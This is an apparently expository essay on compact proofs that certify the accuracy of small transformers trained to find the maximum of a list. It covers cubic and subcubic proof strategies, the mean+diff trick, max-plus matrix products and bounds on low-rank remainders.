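For each $m$, there are $1 + 4m + 2m^2$ cases, which gives 178,816 in total for $m$ from 0 to 63. These cases cover $(m+1)^4 - m^4$ lists for each $m$, which sums to $64^4$, so the algorithm covers every list exactly once. For lists of length $K$, the number of cases for each $m$ is $1 + Km + (K-2)m^2$, so the total grows linearly with $K$, while the number of lists grows exponentially. At length 20, there are 1,576,576 cases.

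### Sharing work between cases

Running the model on each pure sequence would repeat a lot of arithmetic. Gross and colleagues avoid this by first computing the five tables over tokens and positions, then a few tables that many cases share. One holds the worst effect of the direct path over all rivals, for each pair of largest and final tokens. Another holds the worst effect of attention over all rivals, for each pair of largest and attended tokens. Each of these two tables takes on the order of $64^3$ steps to fill, since every entry requires a search through the rivals.

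Checking each case then requires only the attention weights for its two orders and a weighted sum of values already in the tables, which takes a number of steps proportional to $K$. With about $V^3 K$ cases for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the total number of steps grows as $V^3K^2$, hence the name "cubic proof". For brute force, it grows as $V^{K+1}Kd$, where $d$ is the width of the model. For lists of four numbers, the cubic proof takes roughly 190 operations per case, including those for building the tables.

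### The bounds

For length 4, the cubic proof gives a lower bound on accuracy that averages 0.9531 across the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. The proof takes about $2^{25}$ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the estimated $2^{47}$ for brute force. By the same estimates, $2^{25}$ operations would only be enough to run the model on four lists.

Gross and colleagues then trained another 604 models on longer lists, including some with a vocabulary of 128 numbers, and applied the same proof. They estimated these models' true accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than others and corrects for the difference.

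| List length | Vocabulary | Cases | Operations | Proved accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 178,816 | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | 99.92% (exact) |
| 5 | 64 | 266,176 | $2^{26}$ | 94.1% | 99.90% |
| 10 | 64 | 702,976 | $2^{28}$ | 91.4% | 99.88% |
| 20 | 64 | 1,576,576 | $2^{29}$ | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 128 | 5,608,448 | $2^{31}$ | 88.2% | 99.72% |

The proofs for lists of length 5, 10 and 20 with a vocabulary of 64 numbers ran in under two minutes. Increasing the list length from 4 to 20 multiplies the computation by about 16, while the number of possible lists grows by a factor of about $10^{29}$. Doubling the vocabulary multiplies the computation by eight, as expected for a proof with cubic scaling.

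Gross and colleagues give 0.9531 for length 4 in the fourteenth and latest version of the paper, dated December 2024. A higher figure of 0.9845, which also circulated in 2024, comes from an earlier set of results.

### Where the proof loses accuracy

The models get fewer than one in a thousand lists of length 4 wrong, so nearly all of the missing 4.7% is lists that they get right but the proof can't confirm. The difficult lists contain a number just below the largest.

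With the average score step of 1.236, the largest number gets 3.44 times the attention weight of one copy of the next number down, so against three copies it gets 0.534 of the attention. If the model copies both numbers equally strongly, it answers with the one that gets more than half of the attention, so it is right against three copies but would be wrong against four. Against nineteen copies, the largest number would get only 0.153 of the attention, and a model would need a step of at least $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ to answer correctly. However, the step of 1.236 comes from models trained on lists of four, and models trained on longer lists may have larger steps.

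With so little margin, even small replacements matter, and the algorithm makes a large one by picking the worst rival separately for each part of the computation. Suppose that a list has one 62, two 61s and a final token too small to get any attention. The 62 gets a weight of 0.63 and the 61s share 0.37. Suppose also that attending to 62 puts the rival 61 behind 62 by 20 logits and the rival 50 behind by only 7, while attending to 61 puts 61 ahead of 62 by 20 and leaves 50 level with 62. These are round numbers, but similar to those in the trained models.

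| Rival | Effect of the 62 | Effect of the 61s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | −12.6 | +7.4 | −5.2 |
| 50 | −4.4 | 0 | −4.4 |
| Worst of each | −4.4 | +7.4 | +3.0 |

Both rivals score well below the correct answer, so the model is right. But the proof combines the 62's small lead over 50 with the 61s' large boost to 61, as though both concerned the same rival, and so cannot rule out an error. It can then add the direct path's worst case for yet another rival. The algorithm uses the same rival throughout only when there are no free positions.

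This follows from the cubic budget. Following one rival through the whole sum would mean splitting cases by four tokens, which multiplies the work for each case by up to 63. Gross and colleagues point out that their approach allows combining the parts either before or after looking for the worst rival. At length 4, a proof that combined them first would probably take no more than about $2^{31}$ operations, far fewer than brute force, and its bound would be at least as tight.

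The proof also loosens the bound by choosing the worst order for the attention scores and the worst position for PVOU separately. The effect is small here because the position tables have small entries.

The other large loss comes from how the algorithm counts. If a list fails with 61 in both free positions, the algorithm discards every list that has a 61 in either of them. With 62 as the largest number, there are 123 ways to fill two free positions using at least one 61. One of these is the pair that failed. The other 122 combine a 61 with a smaller number, and the model probably gets most of them right, since a single 61 takes much less attention than two.

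A simple calculation suggests how often this happens. Suppose that, for every largest number, only the next number down was unsafe. The algorithm would then count almost exactly $(63/64)^{K-1}$ of all lists. This is 0.954 for $K = 4$ and 0.939 for $K = 5$, close to the actual bounds of 0.953 and 0.941. The bounds for short lists are therefore about what you would expect if the proof failed on one number for each largest number, though the real pattern of failures is surely less regular.

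For longer lists, the same assumption is too pessimistic. It predicts bounds of 0.868 at length 10 and 0.741 at length 20, while the actual bounds are 0.914 and 0.884. So in many cases the next number down must be safe even when it fills 18 of the 20 positions, probably because these models have a larger score step. About a quarter of random 20-number lists contain the next number down before the final position, so training includes many examples where the model has to distinguish it from the maximum. With 128 numbers and lists of 10, the assumption is too optimistic. It predicts 0.932, but the actual bound is 0.882, which suggests that the proof usually fails on the nearest one or two numbers.

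The lists that make a token unsafe are extremely rare in long inputs. For example, only 20 of the $64^{20}$ lists of length 20 contain one 62 and nineteen 61s, so a model could get them all wrong without measurably changing its accuracy. But the proof uses lists like these to decide whether to count millions of others, so its bound falls with length much faster than the true accuracy does.

No fixed model could pass such checks at every length. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, with a finite vocabulary, every weight in an attention head that looks at the whole input falls below any chosen threshold once the input is long enough. This happens because the scores can differ only by a limited amount, and enough competing tokens outweigh that difference. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports the effect on a similar task, where each item has a class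 and a priority and the answer is the class of the highest-priority item. A published softmax network was right on 22.6% of sets of 4,096 items. A new type of layer, trained on sets of 5 to 16 items, was right on at least 99.95% at every size up to 16,384.

Gross and colleagues don't run into this limit because they train separate models for each list length, and each proof covers only lists of the length its model was trained on.

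## What is lost when the proof checks only pairs of tokens?

The cubic proof certifies about 95% accuracy, but its computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. Although this hardly matters with 64 tokens, one pass over all triples of a language model's 50,000 tokens would take about $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ steps, compared with $2.5 \times 10^9$ for all pairs. Gross and colleagues therefore also wrote "subcubic" proofs, which never loop over three tokens at once. For lists of four numbers, the basic version needs about a sixteenth of the cubic proof's computation, and its accuracy bound averages 70.2%.

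It isn't obvious why the bound has to fall so far. The model's computation already consists mostly of tables over pairs of tokens, and a standard method solves many problems of this kind exactly.

### When factoring costs nothing

Dynamic programming solves a large problem by solving small parts of it once, storing the answers in a table and reusing them. Suppose we have two tables, $f(x,y)$ and $g(y,z)$, and want the smallest possible value of their sum. If each variable has 64 values, there are 262,144 combinations. But once we fix $y$, the choice of $x$ affects only $f$ and the choice of $z$ affects only $g$, so we can settle them separately:

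$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y) + g(y,z)] = \min_y \Big[\min_x f(x,y) + \min_z g(y,z)\Big]$$

This method reads each of the 8,192 table entries once and then compares 64 sums. The work is quadratic and the answer is exact, so factoring loses no precision here.

Dechter (2013), in *Bucket elimination*, presents the general method as an extension of dynamic programming. To eliminate a variable, we add together every table that mentions it and keep only the best value for each setting of the other variables. This gives a new, smaller table, and we repeat with the next variable. The work grows exponentially with the induced width, which is roughly the largest number of other variables that share a table with a variable when we eliminate it (Ihler, Flerova and colleagues, 2012, *Join-graph based cost-shifting schemes*). In the chain $x$–$y$–$z$ the induced width is 1, so no step involves more than two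 variables. If every pair of the three variables shared a table, it would be 2, and the work would be cubic.

### A separate verdict for every pair

In the proof, the three variables are the final token $q$, the largest token $m$ and the rival output $r$. Take the simplest situation, where the head puts all its attention on the largest token. Leaving out the small position effects, the model is right if every rival satisfies

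$$\text{EU}[q,r] - \text{EU}[q,m] + D[m,r] < 0$$

where EU is the table for the direct path and $D[m,r] = \text{EVOU}[m,r] - \text{EVOU}[m,m]$ is the effect of attending to $m$ on the rival, relative to the correct answer.

A bound on accuracy comes from counting lists, so the proof needs a verdict for each pair of a final token and a largest token. It has to compute

$$P[q,m] = \max_{r \ne m}\,\big(\text{EU}[q,r] + D[m,r]\big)$$

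for every pair and check that the result is below $\text{EU}[q,m]$. This is a max-plus matrix product, which is ordinary matrix multiplication with addition in place of multiplication and a maximum in place of the sum. *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) defines the min-plus product, which is the same operation with all the signs reversed. The standard method tries every rival for every pair, so it takes cubic time.

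The shortcut for $f$ and $g$ doesn't work here. If we fix the rival and then pick the worst final token and the worst largest token, we get one number for the whole vocabulary, but we need one for each pair. Even checking whether any pair fails would be difficult, because the term $\text{EU}[q,m]$ depends on both the final token and the largest one. Each pair of the three variables then appears together in some term, so elimination takes cubic time.

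Gross and colleagues introduce their main remedy, the "mean+diff" trick, by asking for a lower bound on the minimum of $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ while looping over only two variables at a time. This example doesn't need the trick, because dynamic programming finds the minimum exactly. The trick is useful in the proof because the problem there is harder, with a maximum over rivals for each pair.

The full problem is at least as hard as this simplified one. In the real model, an attention weight multiplies $D$ and can depend on the final token, and the other tokens in the list also contribute.

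### Is cubic time necessary?

In March 2026, *Universe Reduction for APSP* still described the existence of a truly subcubic algorithm, one whose running time has an exponent below 3, as a major open question. That October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented the first such algorithm, which Anthropic's model Claude discovered. It takes on the order of $n^{2.9995}$ steps for $n$-by-$n$ tables whose entries are integers that aren't too large. The same month, *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) lowered the exponent to 2.9964.

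This settles the theoretical question but barely reduces the work a proof takes. With 50,000 tokens, the two exponents would cut that work by about 0.5% and 4%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which could easily cancel the reduction.

The new algorithms turn the problem into counting triangles in unweighted graphs, which they do with integer matrix multiplication rather than dynamic programming. Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite an older result that any fixed sequence of additions and minimums needs $n^3$ operations to compute the product. Variable elimination uses only those operations, so it can't compute the whole product exactly in less than cubic time, however we arrange the tables.

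The proof needs only a yes or no for each pair, but this doesn't make the problem fundamentally easier. Negative Triangle is the problem of deciding whether a graph with weighted edges contains a triangle whose weights add up to less than zero. Deciding whether any rival beats the correct answer is the same problem with the signs reversed, and the triangle's corners are a final token, a largest token and a rival. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list Negative Triangle among the problems equivalent to the min-plus product, so a truly subcubic method for either gives one for the other.

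Giving the checker a finished product to verify doesn't obviously help either, because Saha and Ye include verification in their list of equivalent problems. These equivalences concern arbitrary tables, but the tables in a max-of-K model come from matrix products that pass through only 32 dimensions, so a faster exact method may exist for them.

### Letting each part choose its own rival

The simplest way to get down to quadratic time is to take the maximum of each table separately:

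$$\max_r\,\big(\text{EU}[q,r] + D[m,r]\big) \le \max_r \text{EU}[q,r] + \max_r D[m,r]$$

The first term on the right depends only on the final token and the second only on the largest token, so the proof can compute each once and reuse it for every pair. As in the cubic proof, the two maxima may come from different rivals.

Optimization researchers call this mini-bucket elimination. When the tables that share a variable are too large to combine, the method splits them into groups and handles each group separately. Ihler and colleagues show that this is the same as giving each group its own copy of the variable and letting the copies take different values. For a maximum, the result is an upper bound. *On the Practical use of Variable Elimination in Constraint Optimization Problems* (2011) describes the version for minimization, where the result is a lower bound. *Mini-Bucket Heuristics for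 Improved Search* (2013) points out that the quality of the bound depends on how finely the method splits the tables.

The basic subcubic proof makes several splits of this kind. It loops over the largest token, the final token and the number of positions that don't hold the largest token. For lists of four numbers, this gives 6,301 cases, compared with 178,816 in the cubic proof. Without the mean+diff trick, when at least one position holds a smaller token, the proof accepts a case if

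$$S_q + W_m + \alpha A_m + (1 - \alpha)B < 0$$

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $S_q$ | Highest minus lowest entry in the final token's row of EU |
| $W_m$ | Worst effect of any position on any rival, relative to the correct answer |
| $A_m$ | Strongest rival's entry minus the correct one in the largest token's row of EVOU |
| $B$ | Widest spread between highest and lowest entries in the EVOU row of any smaller token |
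| $\alpha$ | Lowest share of attention that the largest token can get |

$A_m$ is negative when the model copies the largest token properly, and all the other terms offset it. Up to four different rivals can contribute to one sum. The smaller token that draws the most attention determines $\alpha$, and it can differ from the one that determines $B$. The final token still determines the attention scores, but when it receives attention itself, the proof treats it like any other smaller token.

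Gross and colleagues found that proofs of this form certify only 34.9% accuracy on average.

### The mean+diff trick

In the trained models, the direct path mostly adds the same slight preference for large outputs whatever the final token is. Taking separate maxima for the direct path and attention ignores this information, because the two maxima can come from different competing outputs.

The trick is to move the common part of the direct path into the other table before taking any maximum. Let $h(r)$ be the average of $\text{EU}[q,r]$ over all final tokens. Adding and subtracting it changes nothing:

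$$\text{EU}[q,r] + D[m,r] = \big(h(r) + D[m,r]\big) + \big(\text{EU}[q,r] - h(r)\big)$$

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so

$$\max_r\,\big(\text{EU}[q,r] + D[m,r]\big) \le \max_r\,\big(h(r) + D[m,r]\big) + \max_r\,\big(\text{EU}[q,r] - h(r)\big)$$

Each maximum on the right still involves only two tokens, so the work remains quadratic. The term $\text{EU}[q,m]$ for the correct answer splits in the same way. Its average, $h(m)$, depends only on the largest token, and the proof covers the remainder by taking its full spread across the final token's row.

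This invented example has two final tokens, 10 and 20, and two rivals, 63 and 5. The largest token is 62, and all the numbers are relative to the correct answer.

| | Rival 63 | Rival 5 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path, final token 10 | +7.0 | −3.4 | +7.0 |
| Direct path, final token 20 | +7.0 | −3.0 | +7.0 |
| Attention | −12.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| True total, final token 10 | −5.0 | −5.4 | −5.0 |
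| True total, final token 20 | −5.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Average direct path plus attention | −5.0 | −5.2 | −5.0 |
| Left over, final token 10 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Left over, final token 20 | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The model is right by 5 logits in both cases. Taking the maxima separately gives a bound of $7 - 2 = +5$, which is off by 10, so the proof fails. With mean+diff, the bound is exact for final token 10, at −5.0, and is −4.8 for final token 20.

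If every leftover is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value, the bound is at most $2\varepsilon$ too high. Taking the maximum of each table separately can make the bound too high by any amount, because the two tables can contain opposite terms of any size that cancel in the true sum.

The mean+diff trick can also make a bound worse, as Gross and colleagues note. Suppose the direct path adds 10 to one rival when the final token is 20 and adds nothing otherwise, and the attention table is all zeros. The average for that rival is 5. For final token 10, taking separate maxima gives the exact answer, 0, while mean+diff gives 5. A proof can avoid this by computing both bounds and keeping the lower one.

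Ihler and colleagues use the same idea, which they call "cost shifting", to tighten mini-bucket bounds. They add a function of the shared variable to one table and subtract it from another, which leaves the total unchanged but alters the separate maxima. For a chain, they show that the bound is exact if the function is computed as in dynamic programming, by taking the largest value the other table can reach for each value of the shared variable.

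No single shift does this for the proof, because the ideal shift differs for each largest token. Comparing a separate shift for every largest token with every final token would make the running time cubic again. But a proof could try a fixed number of shifts and keep the best bound for each pair. Ten shifts would take about ten times as much computation as one, whatever the vocabulary size. The theorem behind mean+diff allows any function in place of the average, and Gross and colleagues also tried one from a singular value decomposition.

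The actual proof applies the trick to both the direct path and the attention on the largest token, since neither depends much on the final token. The average direct path, the position effects and the effect of attending to the largest token must then all use the same rival. Only the leftovers and the smaller tokens still have their own worst cases. The initial step of splitting up the model used the same trick to move the average position embedding into the token tables.

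### The gap rule

The cubic proof also tested each smaller token separately for every combination of largest and final token, which takes too much computation for a subcubic proof. The subcubic proof instead uses a single number, the gap. If the gap is 3 and the largest token is 62, the proof considers only lists in which every other token is either 62 or at most 59. It treats all the tokens up to 59 together, using the worst attention and the worst effect on the output that any of them could have. It counts every list that has 62 as its largest token and also contains a 60 or 61 as wrong.

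This works because the trained model's attention scores rise with the size of the token. Of the tokens below the cutoff, the one closest to it therefore usually draws the most attention, so the largest token's share can't fall much below what it gets against copies of that token. If the scores rose and fell irregularly, a distant token could draw as much attention as a close one, and a gap wouldn't help.

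The gap can differ for each combination of largest token, final token and number of smaller tokens. Gross and colleagues say that the naive search for the right gaps takes longer than brute force. But the search isn't part of the proof, which only has to store the gaps and verify that each one works. A badly chosen gap lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it.

In the most closely examined model, the gaps are usually between 1 and 5. A proof that relies on them does not cover about 6.9% of all lists.

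### Why close runners-up are so costly

In this model, attending fully to the largest token usually puts the correct answer at least 7 logits ahead, while Gross and colleagues put the average spread within a smaller token's row at about 43. If we use these as round numbers and leave out the direct path and the position effects, the proof's sum is

$$-7\alpha + 43(1 - \alpha) = 43 - 50\alpha$$

so the largest token needs more than 86% of the attention. The table below shows when it gets that much, using the average score step of 1.236 across all the models.

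| Distance below the largest | Attention on the largest, against one copy | Sum | Attention on the largest, against three copies | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.5% | +4.3 | 53.4% | +16.3 |
| 2 | 92.2% | −3.1 | 79.8% | +3.1 |
| 3 | 97.6% | −5.8 | 93.2% | −3.6 |
| 4 | 99.3% | −6.6 | 97.9% | −6.0 |
| 5 | 99.8% | −6.9 | 99.4% | −6.7 |

The proof fails when the sum is positive. It fails against even a single copy of the next number down, and against three copies it needs a distance of at least 3. The direct path and the position effects can only increase the required distances.

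The model does much better than the proof guarantees. Suppose a list has one 62, one 61 and two tokens too small to matter. Suppose also that attending to either large token raises its own logit by 21.7 relative to the other's, the average lead of a diagonal entry in EVOU. The 62 gets 77.5% of the attention and the 61 gets 22.5%, so the correct answer leads 61 by about 12 logits. The proof can't confirm this because it combines the 62's lead of only 7 over its strongest rival with a boost of 43 to an unspecified rival.

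A runner-up far from the largest token has little effect, because a boost of 43 at 0.7% of the attention adds only 0.3 logits. If the runner-up is close, the result depends on which outputs it boosts. Checking this would require comparing the largest token, the runner-up and the rival together, which is another max-plus product.

### The bounds

For lists of four numbers, the basic subcubic proof with mean+diff certifies an average accuracy of 70.2% over the 151 models, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. Without mean+diff, the average is 34.9% and the standard deviation is 8.0 points. Both versions take about $2^{21}$ operations, so mean+diff doubles the average bound with almost no extra computation. In the earlier set of results, where the cubic proof certified 98.45%, the corresponding figures are 83.2% and 75.8%.

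Gross and colleagues ran the same proofs on the models for longer lists.

| List length | Vocabulary | Cubic proof | Subcubic with mean+diff | Subcubic without | Operations, cubic | Operations, subcubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 95.3% | 70.2% | 34.9% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{21}$ |
| 5 | 64 | 94.1% | 70.5% | 40.5% | $2^{26}$ | $2^{22}$ |
| 10 | 64 | 91.4% | 67.4% | 53.9% | $2^{28}$ | $2^{23}$ |
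| 20 | 64 | 88.4% | 56.1% | 48.6% | $2^{29}$ | $2^{24}$ |
| 10 | 128 | 88.2% | 62.2% | 39.0% | $2^{31}$ | $2^{24}$ |

The subcubic proofs save a factor of 16 or 32 over the cubic proof with 64 tokens, and a factor of 128 with 128 tokens. The saving would be far larger with a language model's vocabulary. But the cubic proof is already fast at the sizes in the table, so there is little practical reason to accept the weaker bound. The subcubic proofs mainly test whether the approach could work at larger sizes.

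We can compare the losses by converting each into the single gap that would produce it. If every case had the same gap $g$ and nothing else caused a loss, the proof would count $(65-g)^K$ of the $64^K$ lists of length $K$. For lists of four numbers, it would leave out 6.1% with a gap of 2 and 11.9% with a gap of 3. The 6.9% loss for the closely studied model therefore corresponds to a gap of about 2.1.

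The average bound of 70.2% corresponds to a gap of about 6.4, so the proof loses much more than the gaps alone would explain. The 6.9% comes from gaps based on the model's true behaviour, which the proof still has to verify using separate worst cases. Often it can't, and it then loses the entire case. The closely studied model does better than average, with 78.4% certified by a version of the proof that also uses a low-rank approximation of the attention table. That corresponds to a gap of about 4.8, so in this model too, the separate worst cases probably lower the bound more than the gap rule does.

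The equivalent gap shrinks to 3.5 for lists of length 10 and 2.8 for lists of length 20. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained on longer lists separate neighbouring numbers more sharply. The bound still falls, because a list of 20 numbers is much more likely to contain another number close to the largest. Even a gap of 2 would leave 27% of these lists unproven.

Some of the loss seems avoidable in quadratic time. The proof uses the spread of 43 between the highest and lowest entries in a row, which treats the correct answer as always having the lowest entry. It could instead look up the correct answer's own entry, since a table of smaller tokens against largest tokens has only two variables. If the typical boost were then 21.7, a runner-up two below the largest would usually pass even with three copies. Gross and colleagues sketch a similar extension, with separate worst cases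 for tokens inside and outside the gap, but had not implemented it.

A proof could also treat each rival exactly for the five tokens just below each largest one. There would be about $5 \times 64$ pairs of tokens with 64 rivals each, so the work would still grow only with the square of the vocabulary. This would target the lists that the current proof does not cover, although the final token would still need some form of mean+diff.

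Checking the cases is no longer the largest part of the computation. Multiplying out the five tables takes about 1.4 million of the roughly 2 million additions and multiplications.

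## Can the proof avoid multiplying out the weight matrices?

The proof builds a table over pairs of tokens by multiplying a matrix with a row for every token by a matrix with a column for every token. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a model of width $d$, this takes about $V^2 d$ multiplications. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, each table would take $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ multiplications, although the embedding matrix has only $5 \times 10^7$ weights.

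Gross agreed on AXRP that multiplying out the matrices isn't a serious computational burden, even for large networks. But the shortest proof one could hope for would use each weight only about once, so it couldn't compute the tables. When a network has nonlinear functions between its matrices, there is also no single product to compute, so a proof needs another way to show that small numbers stay small. The max-of-K models are an easy place to look for such a method.

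### Splitting the score table

The score table, EQKE, is the best candidate because, as Gross and colleagues found, a single product of one column and one row describes it almost completely:

$$\text{EQKE}[q,t] = \sigma\, c_q\, r_t + R[q,t]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the first singular value, $c$ has one number for each final token $q$, $r$ has one for each attended token $t$, and $R$ is the remainder. Dropping $R$ leaves a low-rank approximation that needs 129 numbers instead of 4,096. Finding this approximation takes about $Vd^2$ steps, because the table is the product of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one.

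The proof can't drop the remainder $R$. Gross thinks the model becomes slightly more accurate without it, but a proof that ignored $R$ would be about that altered model. So the proof computes the simple part exactly and replaces $R$ with its worst case.

Since attention depends only on differences between scores, what matters is the largest entry in a row of $R$ minus the smallest, which we can call the row difference, $\rho_q$. For the largest token $m$ and any smaller token $t$,

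$$\text{EQKE}[q,m] - \text{EQKE}[q,t] \ge \sigma\, c_q (r_m - r_t) - \rho_q$$

The row difference reduces the lead that the proof can guarantee for the largest token. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely (random seed 123), the score rises by about 6.9 per token before the division by $\sqrt{32}$, so a row difference of 6.9 would cancel token 62's entire lead over token 61.

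Gross and colleagues get a smaller remainder by separately splitting each of the four matrices that are multiplied to form the table. They split each of the two embedding matrices into two simple parts and a leftover, and $Q$ and $K$ each into one simple part and a leftover. Multiplying these out gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 36$ products. Thirty-five contain a simple part, so the proof can compute their total in about $V^2$ steps. The remaining one, the product of the four leftovers, takes much more computation.

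That last product is small. Its largest row difference is 1.85, about a quarter of the step between neighbouring tokens. But finding this number requires the full multiplication, so the proof needs an upper bound that takes less computation.

### Bounding a product without computing it

The main tool is an inequality that Gross and colleagues call the "max row-diff trick". Take a row $a$ and a matrix $B$. The difference between two entries of their product is

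$$(aB)_i - (aB)_j = \sum_k a_k (B_{ki} - B_{kj})$$

The true row difference uses one pair $i, j$ for the whole sum. If we let every term choose its own pair, the result can only increase. For a positive $a_k$, the worst choice is the largest entry in row $k$ of $B$ minus the smallest. For a negative $a_k$, it is the same pair in the opposite order. Either way, the term is $|a_k|$ times the row difference $s_k$ of row $k$, so

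$$\max_{i,j}\,\big[(aB)_i - (aB)_j\big] \le \sum_k |a_k|\, s_k$$

The values $s_k$ don't depend on $a$, so the proof computes them once and reuses them for every row. For a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows and a matrix $B$ of size $m \times p$, this takes about $nm + mp$ steps, compared with $nmp$ for multiplying out $AB$.

Suppose $B$ has rows $(3, 0, 1)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$, whose row differences are 3 and 2. For $a = (1, 1)$, the product is $(5, 0, 2)$ and the bound of 5 is exact. For $a = (1, -1)$, the product is $(1, 0, 0)$, which has a row difference of 1, but the bound is still 5 because it uses the absolute values of the entries of $a$ and so misses the cancellation between the rows.

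The same inequality extends to longer products. Write $s(M)$ for the column of row differences of a matrix $M$, and $|A|$ for $A$ with every entry made positive. The inequality becomes $s(AB) \le |A|\,s(B)$. We can treat $ABC$ as $A$ times $BC$ and apply it twice:

$$s(ABC) \le |A|\,s(BC) \le |A|\,|B|\,s(C)$$

The second step is valid because $|A|$ has no negative entries. Each further matrix requires one more matrix-by-column multiplication, so the total work is proportional to the number of weights. For the four leftovers this takes about 6,000 steps, compared with 262,144 multiplications for the full product. A compromise is to multiply the leftovers in two pairs, which takes about $Vd^2$ steps, and apply the inequality once to the results.

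Singular values also bound the difference between two entries in a row. Subtracting entry $j$ from entry $i$ means multiplying the row by a column with 1 in place $i$, −1 in place $j$ and 0 elsewhere. That column has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the matrix can stretch a column by at most its largest singular value $\sigma_1$, so the difference is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_1$. To avoid multiplying the matrices, the proof can use $\sigma_1(AB) \le \sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B)$. It can also replace each $\sigma_1$ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never smaller and takes only one pass over the matrix to compute.

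Gross and colleagues report the bound each method gives for seed 123. The third column is each bound divided by 6.9, which is the number of steps between neighbouring tokens that the bound would cancel.

| Method | Bound on the row difference | In token steps | Work grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 | $V^2d$ |
| Row-diff inequality, after removing two leading components | 5.67 | 0.8 | $Vd^2$ |
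| First singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 | $Vd^2$ |
| First singular values, factor by factor | 43 | 6.2 | $Vd^2$ |
| Recursive row-diff inequality | 97 | 14 | $Vd$ |
| Frobenius norms, factor by factor | 2,732 | 396 | $Vd$ |

The 5.67 comes from removing the two leading components from all four matrices. With the original leftovers, the same inequality gives 7.94. Subtracting an average row first, as in mean+diff, barely changes either figure, because the removed components already contain nearly everything the rows have in common.

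The Frobenius bound is useless because its allowance of 396 steps exceeds the largest possible distance between two tokens, which is the 63 steps between 0 and 63.

### What this costs in accuracy

A proof that uses a low-rank approximation for the scores loses little accuracy if it bounds the remainder well. These are the averages over the 151 models for lists of four numbers.

| Treatment of the score table | Work for that table grows as | Proved accuracy | Operations for the whole proof |
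|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied out | $V^2d$ | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Low-rank, with the row-diff inequality | $Vd^2$ | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank, with singular values only | $Vd^2$ | 28.4% | $2^{22}$ |
| Low-rank, with the recursive inequality | $Vd$ | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ |

Avoiding the multiplication saves no computation at this size. The vocabulary is only twice the width, so $Vd^2$ is half of $V^2d$, and the proof also has to verify the singular value decompositions. With 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,000, $Vd^2$ would be 50 times smaller than $V^2d$, and $Vd$ would be 50,000 times smaller.

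The token steps roughly predict the losses in the accuracy bounds. If an error cancels one step, other tokens should have to be one step further below the largest for the proof to work. To test this, we can convert each accuracy bound into the single gap that would produce it, as for the earlier proofs. The fall from 70.2% to 67.5% corresponds to widening the gap from 6.4 to 7.0, an increase of 0.6, compared with the 0.8 predicted from the remainder bound for seed 123. The recursive version widens the gap by 10.6, compared with a predicted 14. The actual increases are probably smaller than predicted because 5.67 and 97 are for the worst row, while the proof can use a separate bound for each row.

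The 28.4% looks odd because a bound based on singular values cancels far fewer steps than the recursive inequality. The likely explanation is that this version also omits mean+diff. The basic proof without mean+diff certifies 34.9%, and the gap is 2.5 wider at 28.4%. If the proof removes only the leading component of the whole table, the first singular value of the remainder is the table's second, which averages 13 over all the models. That would cancel about 2.7 steps, close to the 2.5 increase. So most of the difference between 67.5% and 28.4% probably doesn't come from the score table.

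The direct path, EU, is a product of only two matrices, so applying the row-diff inequality once bounds it in about $Vd$ steps. This lowers the average bound to 63.3%, or to 61.0% when the proof also uses the low-rank scores. If the proof uses only singular values for the direct path, the bound falls to 0.00034%, or about 57 of the nearly 17 million lists. These are presumably the 64 lists of four identical tokens, which the algorithm handles separately, minus about seven for the smallest tokens, where copying typically fails.

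### Why small errors multiply

The recursive inequality uses every weight in the four leftovers, but its bound is still about 52 times the true row difference because it treats each sum as if all its terms had the same sign.

If the entries of the leftovers were independent random numbers with mean zero, the positive and negative terms in a sum of 32 products would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ times the size of one term. Taking absolute values prevents this cancellation, so the total would be about $0.8 \times 32 \approx 26$ times that size. Each sum would therefore make the bound about 4.5 times too large, and the three sums in a product of four matrices would together make it about 90 times too large. The observed factor is smaller but of the same order.

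The inflation grows with the model's width. At a width of 1,000, the same calculation gives a factor of 25 for each sum and about 16,000 for all three together. A remainder would have to be thousands of times smaller than the attention scores for this kind of bound to be useful.

Singular values have a similar problem. The inequality $\sigma_1(AB) \le \sigma_1(A)\,\sigma_1(B)$ is exact only if the strongest output direction of $B$ lines up with the strongest input direction of $A$. The first singular values of the four leftovers are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, while the first singular value of the matrices' product is 7.6. Multiplying the matrices shows that their strongest directions don't line up, but a proof that treats each matrix separately has to allow for the possibility that they do.

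Errors can build up across layers for the same reason. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines a proof that, at each layer, multiplies the error bound from the previous layer by the most that the layer can magnify any difference, then adds the layer's own error. The paper reports that with current methods, the bounds for a whole model are too loose to guarantee anything.

### Is the remainder just noise?

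One might object that the remainder is harmless and doesn't merit all this effort. It changes the scores by at most a quarter of a step, its entries look normally distributed, and removing it doesn't hurt accuracy. If it is only noise, assuming the worst case for it seems unreasonable.

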